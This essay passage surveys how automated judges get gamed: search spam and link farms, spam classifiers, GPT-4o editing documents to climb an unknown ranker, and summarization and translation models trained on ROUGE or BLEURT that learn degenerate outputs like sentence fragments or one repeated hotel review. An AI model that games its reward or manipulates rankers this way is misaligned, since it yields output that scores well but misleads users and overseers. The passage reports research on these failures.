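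That repair kept working, but publishers could hide words elsewhere. They wrote white text on a white background, or used cloaking, which means sending one version of a page to the search engine's crawler (the program that downloads pages) and another to ordinary visitors. Both methods let publishers write separately for the program and for human readers. Students can't do this, so padding an essay to gain marks from e-rater risks losing marks from a human reader, who sees the same text.

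### Links as evidence from other people

Word matching could go wrong even when nobody was cheating. The standard method of comparing a query with a page favoured very short pages that contained the query and little else. Brin and Page had seen a major search engine respond to the query "Bill Clinton" with a page containing only a picture and a three-word insult. Like "helium, dense, air", the page had the right words but no useful content.

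Their remedy was to use evidence that the page's author had not written. They treated a link as a kind of citation, which counts for more if it comes from an important page. The PageRank of a page *A* is

PR(*A*) = (1 − *d*) + *d* × [PR(*T*₁)/C(*T*₁) + … + PR(*T*ₙ)/C(*T*ₙ)]

Here *T*₁ to *T*ₙ are the pages that link to *A*, and C(*T*) is the number of links on page *T*. Each page therefore divides its influence among the pages it links to. Brin and Page usually set *d* to 0.85. A page with no links to it then has a PageRank of 0.15, while the average over all pages is 1 if every page links somewhere. Google also credited a page with the words in other pages' links to it, and combined both signals with a word score in which, much as in BM25, extra occurrences of a word soon stopped helping.

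Brin and Page argued that a poor page was unlikely to get a link from a site like Yahoo's home page. This is reasonable, but a page doesn't need Yahoo if its owner can create other pages to link to it. Every new page comes with its own 0.15, which it can pass on. A link farm is a group of pages that exist to do this for a single target page. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, proved which arrangement works best. All the boosting pages should link to the target and nothing else, and the target should link back only to boosting pages. If no outside page links to the farm, *k* boosting pages give the target a PageRank of

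(*dk* + 1) / (1 + *d*)

With 1,000 boosting pages and *d* = 0.85, this comes to 460 times the PageRank of the average page. Two farm owners can do better if their targets link to each other instead of back to the boosting pages. If each has 1,000 boosting pages, both targets rise from 460 to 851 times the average. The two farms have no more PageRank in total than before, but less of it goes to the boosting pages, which nobody is meant to visit.

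Farm owners also collected links from outside their farms. They posted links in blog comments, bought expired web addresses that other sites still linked to, and set up useful pages, such as copies of software manuals, with hidden links to the target. It is harder to say how well this worked on the real web. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's taxonomy describes a sample of 748 sites from the AltaVista search engine's index in August 2003, of which 18% were spam. The researchers had sorted the sites into 20 groups by PageRank, and almost a fifth of the sampled sites in the second-highest group were spam. Each group's sample was small, at most 50 sites, but some spammers had clearly reached the upper ranks.

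PageRank still made manipulation more expensive, because a link farm needs web addresses and computers to host its pages, while adding a keyword is free. But the cost fell, and according to the taxonomy, large farms that had been prohibitively expensive a few years earlier were very common by 2005.

### Detecting spam by its statistics

Another approach was to look for signs of manipulation on the page itself. For *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) checked by hand a random sample of 17,168 English pages that Microsoft's MSN Search had collected in August 2004, and labelled 2,364 of them (13.8%) as spam. The share on the web was probably higher, because MSN's crawler had already discarded some spam.

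Stuffed pages differed from ordinary ones in ways that were simple to measure. Most pages with titles of 24 words or more were spam. Of the pages that a standard compression program could shrink to a quarter of their size or less, 70% were spam. Compression works by storing repeated passages only once, so this test would probably also have caught the writer who fooled e-rater by repeating paragraphs several times. Average word length had been one of Page's best predictors of a good essay in the 1960s, but on web pages a high average was a sign of spam. Half of the pages averaging eight letters per word were spam, as was every sampled page averaging ten. Some publishers ran words together, as in "freepictures", to match queries that people typed without spaces.

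The best single test, compressibility, found only 27.9% of the spam, so Ntoulas and colleagues trained a decision tree, a flowchart of questions about a page's measurements that classifies it as spam or not spam. They improved on this by training ten trees in turn, each giving more weight to the pages that earlier trees had misclassified, and combining their votes. Together the trees found 86.2% of the spam and wrongly flagged only 199 of the 14,804 legitimate pages.

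The classifier did not check what a page claimed. Ntoulas and colleagues would have liked to analyse grammar and meaning, but this took too much computing power, so they measured how likely each short run of words was in ordinary English. The publishers of these pages had never tried to get past this classifier, so the 86.2% is a result for writers who were aiming at something else, much like ETS's perfect score against BABEL. The researchers expected some decline as publishers adapted, and called the contest an "arms race". They hoped to catch enough spam to make it more expensive than writing something genuine, and thought they could do this without winning outright. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, making spam more expensive means raising *c*, the cost of shifting a feature, while leaving the feature in the formula.

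### Content farms and the 2011 update

By 2011 some publishers, known as content farms, were matching queries without keyword stuffing. They looked up what people were searching for and produced articles on those subjects. The Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) gave eHow as an example. People complained that the articles weren't much use, but a detector built for repeated words and random text would find little in them, because they were ordinary prose on the right topic.

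In February 2011 Google released Panda, a change to its ranking that noticeably affected 11.8% of American queries. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) said that the update lowered sites that copied content or added little of value, and raised sites with original research, reporting and analysis. The post did not explain how a program could tell the difference, but it offered some evidence that the change worked. A week earlier Google had released a browser extension that let people block sites they disliked. Panda did not use this data, yet it covered 84% of the several dozen sites that people blocked most often.

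This is better evidence than a grader's agreement with the human marks it was fitted to, because the blocklist had played no part in the ranking. But it doesn't show how many good sites also fell, and Softpedia (2011) reported that some smaller websites had suffered. In April, Google (2011) began to use the blocking data in the ranking in some cases where it had high confidence, which affected about 2% of American queries. This made the blocklist less independent as a check on later versions, and presumably gave publishers a reason to block their competitors.

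Google's *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012) lists keyword research among the good kinds of search engine optimization, because it helps publishers use the words that normal people type instead of industry jargon. A physicist who adds "why do balloons rise" to a page on buoyancy makes it easier to find without making it less accurate. If those words are absent, word matching gives the page less credit than it deserves, and Google was in effect asking writers to fix that themselves. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina define spam as anything that aims to raise a page's rank without improving its true value. That definition is harder to apply here, because people can disagree about whether a more familiar word is an improvement.

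### Advantages that an exam board lacks

Search companies could change how they graded pages all the time. In May 2011, HTML Goodies' *Google Guidance On SEO and High Quality Websites* (2011) reported that Google planned more than 500 search improvements for the next year. An exam board can't keep changing its grading like this, because a score of 5 this year has to represent roughly the same standard as a 5 last year. A search engine only has to put today's pages in a good order, and publishers have no right to keep the positions they held last month.

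Search engines could also keep their ranking signals secret. Amit Singhal, who worked on Google's search ranking, said that the company did not disclose its signals "because we don't want folks to game our search results". Google's *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011) gave publishers hurt by Panda a list of questions to ask about their own sites, and advised them to concentrate on their visitors rather than on what they believed the ranking signals were. ETS, by contrast, published descriptions of e-rater's features. This let outsiders such as Perelman examine the program, and students who get a low mark can reasonably expect an explanation of how ETS arrived at it. But coaching schools can also read the descriptions.

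The most important advantage was probably that people used the results. Somebody who clicks on a worthless page can leave it or block the site, and a search company can collect millions of such reactions. Nobody needs a GRE essay after the exam, so its only readers are the people and programs that mark it. Google sought feedback from users from the beginning. Its 1998 prototype let trusted users rate search results and saved their ratings. When Brin and Page changed the ranking formula, they could see how the change would have affected every search that somebody had already rated.

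Readers can easily recognize a page of random keywords, but their feedback may not expose a wrong explanation. Someone who asks why balloons rise may be satisfied with one that is clear but wrong.

### Word order and meaning

In 2019 Google added BERT, a neural network that interprets each word using the words around it. Search Engine Land's *Welcome BERT* gives the example of the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". The word "to" shows the direction of travel, but an engine that only counts words cannot tell a Brazilian going to the United States from an American going to Brazil. The Next Web reported that Google expected BERT to help with one in ten English-language searches in the United States.

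This brought search closer to giving credit for meaning, since a ranker of this kind can in principle distinguish "helium is less dense than air" from "air is less dense than helium". But matching the meaning of a query does not check whether an answer is correct. Both sentences are about the density of helium, and a search engine has no reference answer to compare them with.

### Competing against an unknown ranker

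Neural ranking and secrecy about how it worked made it harder to know which words would raise a page, but publishers can always see which pages rank above others. Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Document Editing for Improved Ranking*, tested how much a language model could do with that information alone. They gave GPT-4o a query, a document and some past rankings, without describing the ranker, and asked it to edit the document to rank higher while staying very similar to the original.

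They compared 192 versions of the prompt in data from earlier ranking competitions, in which students had written and revised documents to rank highly. Two versions did consistently well. One showed GPT-4o pairs of documents and which had ranked higher, and the other showed it whole ranked lists. Showing it only the past winners worked least well, although copying winners is a common strategy among human competitors. The two best prompts worked against two very different rankers. One combined hand-designed features, and the other, E5, was a neural network that turns the query and the document into vectors and compares them by cosine similarity.

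The researchers then entered these two bots in a live competition with 15 queries, against students who did not know they were competing with programs. E5 ranked the documents, and human raters judged each document's quality and relevance. A document counted as valid if at least three of five raters marked it valid rather than keyword-stuffed or useless. The table gives the average change in rank as a share of the largest possible change.

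| | Change in rank | Valid | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot shown pairs | +0.098 | 82.2% | 80.0% |
| Students in the same games | +0.029 | 92.5% | 64.2% |
| Bot shown lists | +0.050 | 91.1% | 80.0% |
| Students in the same games | −0.013 | 73.2% | 66.0% |

Both bots gained more than the students they played against, but the difference was statistically significant only for the bot that was shown pairs. The gains were much smaller than in the tests on old data, where the bots' average promotion was between 0.24 and 0.35. This may be because the students could now respond to what the bots wrote.

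These results are less clear on whether keyword stuffing still raises a document's rank. The students with the most invalid documents fell in rank on average, which suggests that stuffing doesn't help much against a neural ranker. Yet the bot that gained the most rank produced more invalid documents than its opponents. The raters also put stuffed and useless documents in the same category, and the bots were instructed to make faithful edits, so the competition wasn't set up to test stuffing by itself. The experiment does show that a writer can raise a document's rank without knowing the ranking formula, and usually without producing anything a reader would reject.

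The same skill should help publishers get their pages into AI-generated answers. A chatbot that answers from web pages usually relies on a ranker to choose which pages to read, and many rankers compare vectors as E5 does. A page that ranks higher is therefore more likely to be read. The language model also acts as a grader, because it selects which of those pages to use in the answer. Bardas and colleagues measured only rank, not citations, but they point to other researchers who have attacked conversational agents and question-answering systems directly.

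## What happened when systems were trained to raise their word-overlap scores?

Researchers who built translation and summarization systems graded the output with public formulas that they could run as often as they liked. From about 2015, some of them trained their systems directly on those formulas, usually BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries. Both count the words that a system's output shares with a reference, normally a translation or summary written by a person.

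### How BLEU and ROUGE award credit

Both metrics caught on because human grading was slow and expensive. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, estimated that even a simple human evaluation for the Document Understanding Conference, a large American test of summarization programs, would take more than 3,000 hours. A program could score the same summaries in minutes and repeat the scoring after every change to a system.

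Researchers at IBM published BLEU in 2002. It works with n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, so "less dense" is a 2-gram, or bigram. For each *n* from 1 to 4, *p*ₙ is the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference. BLEU combines the four shares:

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

BLEU includes safeguards against both padding and omission. An n-gram earns credit only as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the reference contains "helium" twice, writing it ten times earns no more than writing it twice. The brevity penalty, BP, equals 1 for a translation longer than the reference and *e*^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise, where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* the length of the translation. Without this penalty, a system could get a perfect score by writing only the few words it was surest of.

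ROUGE started from recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the summary contains:

ROUGE-N = matching n-grams / n-grams in the reference

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts bigrams. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its recall is the length of that series divided by the length of the reference. Recall alone favours long summaries, so researchers often combine it with precision, the share of the summary that matches the reference. The combined score is F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. The three answers to the balloon question get these F1 scores:

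| Student's answer | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal ("more dense than air") | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Bare list of keywords | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Correct paraphrase | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |

The reversal shares ten of its eleven words and eight of its ten bigrams with the reference answer. The paraphrase shares only "less", "than" and "air", and no bigrams. The BLEU score is 0.70 for the reversal and 0 for the other two answers.

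Lin designed ROUGE-L partly to account for word order. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", ROUGE-2 gives the same score to "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police", because each shares one bigram with the reference. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5, so it ranks them correctly but still gives half credit to a summary that reverses who killed whom.

Lin tested the metrics by comparing each summarization program's average ROUGE score with its average score from human judges. On 100-word summaries of single documents from 2002, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L all had correlations of .98 or .99 with the judges' scores. On 100-word summaries of several documents at once, ROUGE-1 with a single reference summary had correlations of only .48 to .66, depending on the year. Leaving out common words such as "the" raised these correlations considerably.

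The very high figures are less impressive than they look, partly because the judges were estimating how much of a human-written summary's content each machine summary covered, which is close to what ROUGE measures. Averaging over 295 summaries per program also reduces the effect of chance differences in wording, so a program can get a fair average even if many of its individual scores are unfair. And ROUGE was new, so nobody had yet trained a program to raise its ROUGE score.

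### Training on the score

Translation and summarization models ordinarily read a reference text one word at a time during training and learn to give each next word a high probability. This teaches them little about recovering from their own mistakes, and it treats every other wording as wrong. Reinforcement learning seemed to solve both problems, because the model writes its own complete text and the metric scores all of it.

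*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes an early large-scale attempt. Training on BLEU raised the English-to-French score from 40.35 to 41.16 (researchers usually multiply BLEU and ROUGE by 100). Human raters compared translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6, giving the system an average of 4.46 before this training and 4.44 after it. The BLEU gain and the sample were both small, so the raters could have missed a slight improvement. Still, Google's researchers doubted the benefit enough to leave this step out of their experiments on the company's production data.

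Training on BLEU had done no visible harm to Google's translations, but Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) found in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* that training on ROUGE could make summaries much worse. They used about 287,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with the sites' own highlights as reference summaries. They first trained a model to imitate these summaries, then continued training one version on ROUGE-L alone and another on a mixture of ROUGE-L and imitation.

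In the reward training, the model wrote two summaries of each article. For one, *ŷ*, it always chose the most probable next word. For the other, *y*ˢ, it drew words at random according to their probabilities. Training then reduced this quantity:

loss = [*r*(*ŷ*) − *r*(*y*ˢ)] × Σ log *p*(word)

Here *r* is the ROUGE-L score, and the sum runs over the words of the random summary. If the random summary scores higher, the bracketed term is negative and reducing the loss makes the summary's words more probable; if it scores lower, they become less probable. The reward depends only on overlap with the reference, not on whether the summary's sentences are grammatical or agree with the article.

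To test whether higher scores meant better summaries, the researchers had the models summarize 100 articles they had not trained on. Five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article. The raters did not know which model had written each summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
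| Imitation only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE-L had the highest overlap scores and the lowest ratings. Its most common fault was ending a summary with short, incomplete sentences. One article reported that a technical problem had kept the Formula One driver Jenson Button from starting the Bahrain Grand Prix, and that Lewis Hamilton had finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at every race that season. The model's summary copied the article's opening almost word for word, continued with "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain", and ended with fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has", "The race" and "And". It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the imitation model's summary and 44.00 for the mixture's.

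Button hadn't taken part in the race, but the reference said that Hamilton had "out-qualified and finished ahead of" Rosberg, so most words in the false claim matched it. The fragments could have raised the score too. If a summary of *c* words shares *M* words with a reference of *r* words, its ROUGE-1 F1 is 2*M*/(*c* + *r*). Adding one more word raises the expected score whenever that word's chance of matching is more than half the current score. At a score of 0.50, any chance above one in four is enough, and words like "the", "in" and "and" may well have a higher chance than that. The reward was ROUGE-L, which also requires the matching words to be in the same order, so this is only a rough account of what the model learned. But it fits another of the researchers' observations. When they tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped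 mid-sentence.

### Why mixing in imitation helped

The mixed objective was a weighted sum:

mixed loss = *γ* × reward loss + (1 − *γ*) × imitation loss

Imitation training teaches the model which words are likely to come next in a human-written summary. People almost never write "And." as a sentence, so a model that keeps training on their summaries gives it a very low probability. ROUGE gives the model feedback on the content of the whole summary, while imitation keeps each word plausible after the ones before it. Paulus and colleagues had expected this because they considered probability under a language model a better guide to readability than word overlap.

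Imitation can still influence the model even though they set *γ* to 0.9984, which gives the imitation loss very little weight. The reward loss contains the difference between two ROUGE scores, which is often small and can be positive or negative, so its effects partly cancel out, while imitation consistently moves the model towards human wording.

The mixture made the summaries more fluent, but not necessarily accurate. Its summary of the Bahrain article contains the grammatical but false sentence "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". The raters scored readability and relevance but not accuracy, so we can't tell from their ratings how common such errors were.

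### Choosing the best of 2,048 summaries

Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse because the training itself is unstable. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), at OpenAI, avoided this problem in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* by testing the metrics on the outputs of one unchanged model. The model wrote up to 2,048 summaries of the same Reddit post, and the researchers kept the one that scored highest on a metric. People then judged whether they preferred it to a summary written by the post's author. Because the model was never changed, any loss of quality had to come from selecting by the metric.

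They compared ROUGE with reward models, which are language models trained on tens of thousands of human comparisons to predict which of two summaries a person will prefer. With either method, choosing the top-scoring summary from a larger set of candidates gave better summaries at first. With ROUGE, the improvement stopped sooner and at a much lower quality, and the chosen summaries then got worse.

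The best-of-*N* test has the further advantage that the amount of optimization is easy to calculate. Choosing the best of *N* samples shifts the model's output by at most

log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*

This shift is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is about 6.6 for *N* = 2,048, compared with about 250 for one policy that the same researchers had over-optimized with reinforcement learning. So ROUGE failed under fairly light optimization.

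ROUGE was also a weak guide to begin with. When people compared two summaries by models trained only through imitation, ROUGE matched their choice about 57% of the time. For summaries by a model trained on human preferences, that fell to about 50%, which is chance level, while the reward models still matched people's choices 62% of the time. A metric that helps rank mediocre summaries can therefore become useless once the summaries are good, even if nobody has trained on it.

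The reward models had learned something about meaning. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. But it was biased towards long summaries, and it scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time. With more training against an early reward model, people eventually liked the resulting summaries less and less, while the predicted preference kept rising. To limit this, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted from the reward a penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model, which serves much the same purpose as Paulus and colleagues' mixture.

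### Rewarding summaries that answer questions

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, tried to reward summaries for the information they convey. Their method turns sentences into questions by blanking out names. A program trained to answer questions then reads the summary and tries to fill in the blanks. One score measures how well its answers overlap with the correct ones, and another is the probability it assigns to the correct answer. In the Bahrain example, a blank might replace Hamilton's name in the sentence about finishing ahead of Rosberg. A program that reads the broken summary would probably answer "Button", and the summary would lose credit for the error even though it names the right people.

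This approach resembles the Pyramid method, in which people check a summary fact by fact, but it needs no human effort. It also doesn't need a reference summary, because the questions can come from the article itself.

Scialom and colleagues checked the metrics against the individual ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected. ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of only .13 with readability and .18 with relevance. The question-answering program's confidence did better, at .33 and .31, but these correlations are still weak. All of these figures are far below Lin's .99, partly because they are based on single summaries instead of averages for whole programs. Two of the three models that wrote the summaries had also been trained to raise their ROUGE-L scores.

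Next they fit a combined reward to half of the ratings at a time. Answer confidence had the largest weight in this reward, and ROUGE-L had a smaller one. Three English speakers rated the resulting models on 50 new articles.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Fitted question-answering reward | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
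| Human-written reference | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

The question-answering reward improved relevance with no statistically significant loss of readability. Giving ROUGE-L the same weight as the question-answering scores lowered readability to 5.94. With ROUGE-L alone, readability fell to 2.14, a steeper drop than Paulus and colleagues saw. Scialom and colleagues report that all their reward-trained models combined the reward with imitation, so adding some imitation doesn't reliably protect a model from a bad reward.

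The reference answer about the balloon contains no names of people, places or organizations, so blanking out names would produce no question from it and could not catch the reversal. Even a text full of names can get a quantity, a cause or a "not" wrong without failing any of the questions.

### Metrics that learn which words are similar

Researchers also tried to repair the word comparison itself. BERTScore, from 2019, replaces exact matches with similar ones. It gets a vector for each word from BERT, the network that Google added to its search engine. For every word in the reference, BERTScore finds the most similar word in the candidate text, measured by the cosine between their vectors, and averages the results to get recall:

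recall = (1/*m*) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₘ are the vectors of the reference's words, and *y*ⱼ are the vectors of the candidate's words. Precision swaps the roles of the reference and the candidate, and F1 combines the two scores. The paraphrase about the balloon can now get credit for "weighs less". But the reversal will probably still score very well, because opposites such as "more" and "less" tend to have similar vectors, as they did in latent semantic analysis.

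BLEURT and COMET, both from 2020, each take a network already trained on large amounts of text and train it further to predict the ratings that people give to translations. BLEURT compares a translation with a reference, while COMET also uses the original sentence. Such metrics agree with human raters better than BLEU does, and they give paraphrases much of the credit they lose under BLEU. They can also reduce unearned credit. BLEU deducts the same amount whether a word is replaced with its opposite or with a synonym, and a 2021 evaluation suggested that the neural metrics were less prone to this mistake.

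Numbers and names remained a weakness. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) had a model write 100 translations of each sentence, scored each one against the others with a metric, and kept the one with the highest average score. This also optimizes for a metric without training on it. In the chosen German or English translations, 4.4% of the numbers were wrong with BLEU, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET, and 16.6% with a 2021 version. One translation chosen with COMET had a musician leaving a band in 1980 instead of 1970.

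This may happen because real candidates differ in several ways at once, and COMET scores a smooth translation with the wrong year above a clumsy one with the right year. In an earlier test, where the texts were otherwise perfect, COMET had mostly scored a correct translation above a copy with the numbers swapped. Retraining COMET on artificial examples of such errors helped only partly. In English-to-German translation, the score for matching numbers rose from 89.1 to 90.2, compared with 91.4 for BLEU.

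Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation models to raise their scores on the metrics. An English-to-German model trained with BLEURT began to translate all kinds of sentences as a German hotel review that praised the location and the staff. The review contains a word that doesn't exist in German, "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful". Two versions of it, differing only in a capital letter, made up 1,075 of the model's 3,003 test translations. BLEURT gave the review 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was a sentence wishing somebody sunshine.

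BLEU gives no credit to a text that shares no words with the reference, but BLEURT rewarded a text that had neither the right words nor the right topic. Yan and colleagues traced this fault partly to the training data, which contained many similar hotel reviews. Another learned metric, BARTScore, rewarded a model for repeatedly writing "Mallorca!" Training on BERTScore or COMET did not cause this problem, and combining a learned metric with imitation or other metrics made training more robust.

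In Yan and colleagues' experiments, training on BLEURT collapsed when models translated out of English but stayed stable when they translated into English. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) covers only translation into English and reports much more favourable results. Training on BLEURT lowered the BLEU score for Japanese from 28.81 to 20.75 and for German from 30.21 to 28.94, yet human raters found that the translations left out less of the meaning, although other improvements were uneven. A BLEU score can therefore fall because a system has learned to express the same content in other words, rather than because its translations have become worse.

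### Word overlap as a reward in 2025

These failures mostly involve models that are now far out of date, but the metrics are still used. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes BLEU as widely used for evaluating translations, and ROUGE and BERTScore as popular too. By 2025, developers had turned to reward models for training general-purpose assistants, and in 2026 they also use the verdicts of rubric verifiers.

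Chang and colleagues nevertheless tried BLEU as a reward for modern language models, and it worked surprisingly well. They first tested it on about 900 pairs of chatbot answers that users had compared. With five references written by strong language models, BLEU gave the user's preferred answer the higher score 74.2% of the time. A reward model with 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, did so 75.6% or 77.6% of the time (the paper gives both figures). Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the user's choice 65.1% of the time. BLEU depended heavily on good references, and its agreement with users fell to 60.9% when a small, weak model wrote a single reference.

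They then trained three models on BLEU. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, raised its average score on four instruction-following tests from 34.3 to 44.6. Training on a reward model gave an average of 45.9, and imitation gave 40.0. Human evaluators found the BLEU-trained models' answers about as good as those of models trained on a reward model, so the training improved more than the overlap score.

Several things may explain why these models didn't break down as Paulus and colleagues' did. The models could already write fluently before the reward training began. The references were detailed answers, so matching them often meant including the right facts in the right format. BLEU also counts runs of up to four words, so it gives little credit to stray fragments like "And." The training was short, a single pass over 5,000 prompts. Stiennon and colleagues also saw improvement under light optimization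 and harm only later, so this result doesn't show that BLEU would still work as a reward in much longer training.

BLEU's usefulness also depends on the subject. Most of the training prompts involved writing, and BLEU worked poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because a correct solution can take many forms. For example, "0.5" gets no credit where the reference has "1/2".

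## Did marking fact by fact solve the problem?

BLEU and ROUGE spread credit over all the words in a reference, so in "less dense than air" the word "less" is worth no more than "than". Teachers usually list the points a good answer should make instead, and give credit for each one they find. In the early 2000s, researchers who graded summaries, answers to questions and short exam answers all adopted versions of this method, and today's rubrics work the same way.

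Marking fact by fact takes two steps. Someone divides a good answer into units and decides what each is worth, and then a person or a program decides whether a given text contains each unit. In the evaluations of summaries and question answering, people did both at first.

### Facts that people listed and matched

In 2004 Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced the Pyramid method for grading summaries. Several people summarize the same text, and annotators look for claims that these summaries share, whatever words they use. Each such claim is a content unit, and its weight is the number of people who included it. Suppose four people summarize a textbook page about helium balloons, and a machine summarizes it too:

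| Content unit | Weight | In the machine's summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Helium is less dense than air | 4 | Yes |
| The surrounding air pushes the balloon up | 3 | No |
| The push equals the weight of the displaced air | 2 | Yes |
| A heavy skin can keep the balloon down | 1 | Yes |

The machine's summary earns 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 points. A summary with three units can earn at most 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, so the machine's summary scores 7/9, or 0.78. If the machine had written "more dense" instead of "less dense", its summary would have lost the four points for that unit and scored 3/9, or 0.33, but its ROUGE score would hardly have changed.

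The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began using a similar scheme in 2003 for questions such as "What is the Cassini space probe?" An assessor lists "nuggets", which are facts that a response either does or doesn't contain. Vital nuggets must appear in a good answer, while okay nuggets are welcome but not essential. The Cassini list has eight of each. The assessor reads every answer and matches it to the nuggets by meaning rather than wording.

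Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005), in *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, set out how TREC turned these judgments into a score. (This is Jimmy Lin, not the Lin who designed ROUGE.)

recall = vital nuggets found / vital nuggets in the list

allowance = 100 characters × nuggets found of either kind

precision = 1 if the answer fits within the allowance, otherwise allowance / length

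*F* = (*β*² + 1) × *P* × *R* / (*β*² × *P* + *R*)

TREC set *β* to 3 in 2004, which makes recall count far more than precision. Lin and Demner-Fushman reproduce two newspaper passages about Cassini that together contain three vital and two okay nuggets. Submitted as a complete answer, they would have a recall of 3/8 and an allowance of 500 characters. They are about 400 characters long, not counting spaces, so their precision would be 1 and their *F* score would be 0.40.

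TREC penalized answers for exceeding a length allowance instead of measuring how much of each answer was correct and relevant, because assessors in a pilot study could not consistently count all the facts in an answer. The Cassini answer could therefore add almost 100 characters of false statements without lowering its score, as long as the assessor still found the five nuggets in it.

The labels were also a matter of opinion. Lin and Demner-Fushman disagreed with many of the Cassini labels and saw no workable rule for telling vital nuggets from okay ones. To find out how much this mattered, they changed only the labels and kept the assessors' judgments about which answers contained which nuggets. They compared the resulting rankings of systems using Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. With random labels, the 2004 ranking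 had an average *τ* of only .841 with the official one. Which of the top two systems came first depended largely on which facts were labelled vital. Out of 1,000 random labellings, one came first 511 times and the other 463 times.

Some nuggets were badly written, too. One item on the Cassini list is only a string of keywords: "controversy, protest, launch failure, re-entry, lethal risk, humans, plutonium". The assessor presumably knew what claim this stood for, but even a careful reader would have to guess whether an answer that dismisses the risk should get credit.

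### Replacing the human matcher with word overlap

Researchers who wanted to test a new question-answering system had to wait for the next official evaluation. Lin and Demner-Fushman built a program called POURPRE so that researchers could run tests at any time. POURPRE keeps TREC's nuggets and labels and most of its formula, but replaces the assessor's yes or no with the share of a nugget's words that appear in the answer. If a nugget has four words and a passage in the answer contains three of them, the answer gets 3/4 of the credit for that nugget. The matching words must all come from the same passage, which reduces accidental matches.

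This brought keyword-level credit back into a scheme meant to give credit for meaning. Two of the Cassini nuggets are "NASA primary responsible for Cassini orbiter" and "European Space Agency ESA responsible for Huygens probe". Suppose an answer gets the agencies the wrong way round:

"NASA is responsible for the Huygens probe and the European Space Agency (ESA) for the Cassini orbiter."

It contains five of the six words in the NASA nugget and all eight in the ESA nugget, so POURPRE scores it 0.83 and 1, but an assessor would give it no credit for either.

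Even so, POURPRE ranked systems much as the assessors did. Its best variant overall had a *τ* of .833 with the official ranking for 2004, and .878 or .886 for 2003, depending on *β*. ROUGE did worse in every comparison. Of the 1,431 pairs of systems in 2003, POURPRE put 81 in a different order from the assessors. The two systems in each of these pairs had official scores that differed by at most 0.061, which is within the evaluation's margin of error of about 0.1.

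POURPRE probably did so well because most of the systems copied their answers from news articles. A newspaper passage that contains the words "NASA", "responsible", "Cassini" and "orbiter" is unlikely to name the wrong agency as responsible for the orbiter. The systems also hadn't been tuned to score well on POURPRE, which didn't exist when they entered. A language model writes its own sentences and can easily put the right words into a false one, so this test on copied text is weak evidence of how well word matching would work on a model's answers.

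### Concepts and contradictions in short answers

Short exam answers seem well suited to marking fact by fact, because many need only one or two facts. ETS built c-rater for this purpose (Leacock and Chodorow, 2003). The program looks for the concepts an answer needs and compares grammatical roles such as subject, verb and object, not just words. It can therefore tell "the air lifts the balloon" from "the balloon lifts the air", while accepting "the balloon is lifted by the air" as equivalent to the first.

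C-rater also needs variants of the model answers for each question. For years, people wrote these by hand, which took a lot of time. Sukkarieh and Stoyanchev (2009) automated this step in *Automating Model Building in c-rater* and got comparable accuracy. But accuracy varied widely between concepts. *Automated Grading of Anatomical Objective Structured Practical Exams Using Decision Trees* (Bernard, Sonnadara and colleagues, 2021) cites a range of 55% to 94% for c-rater.

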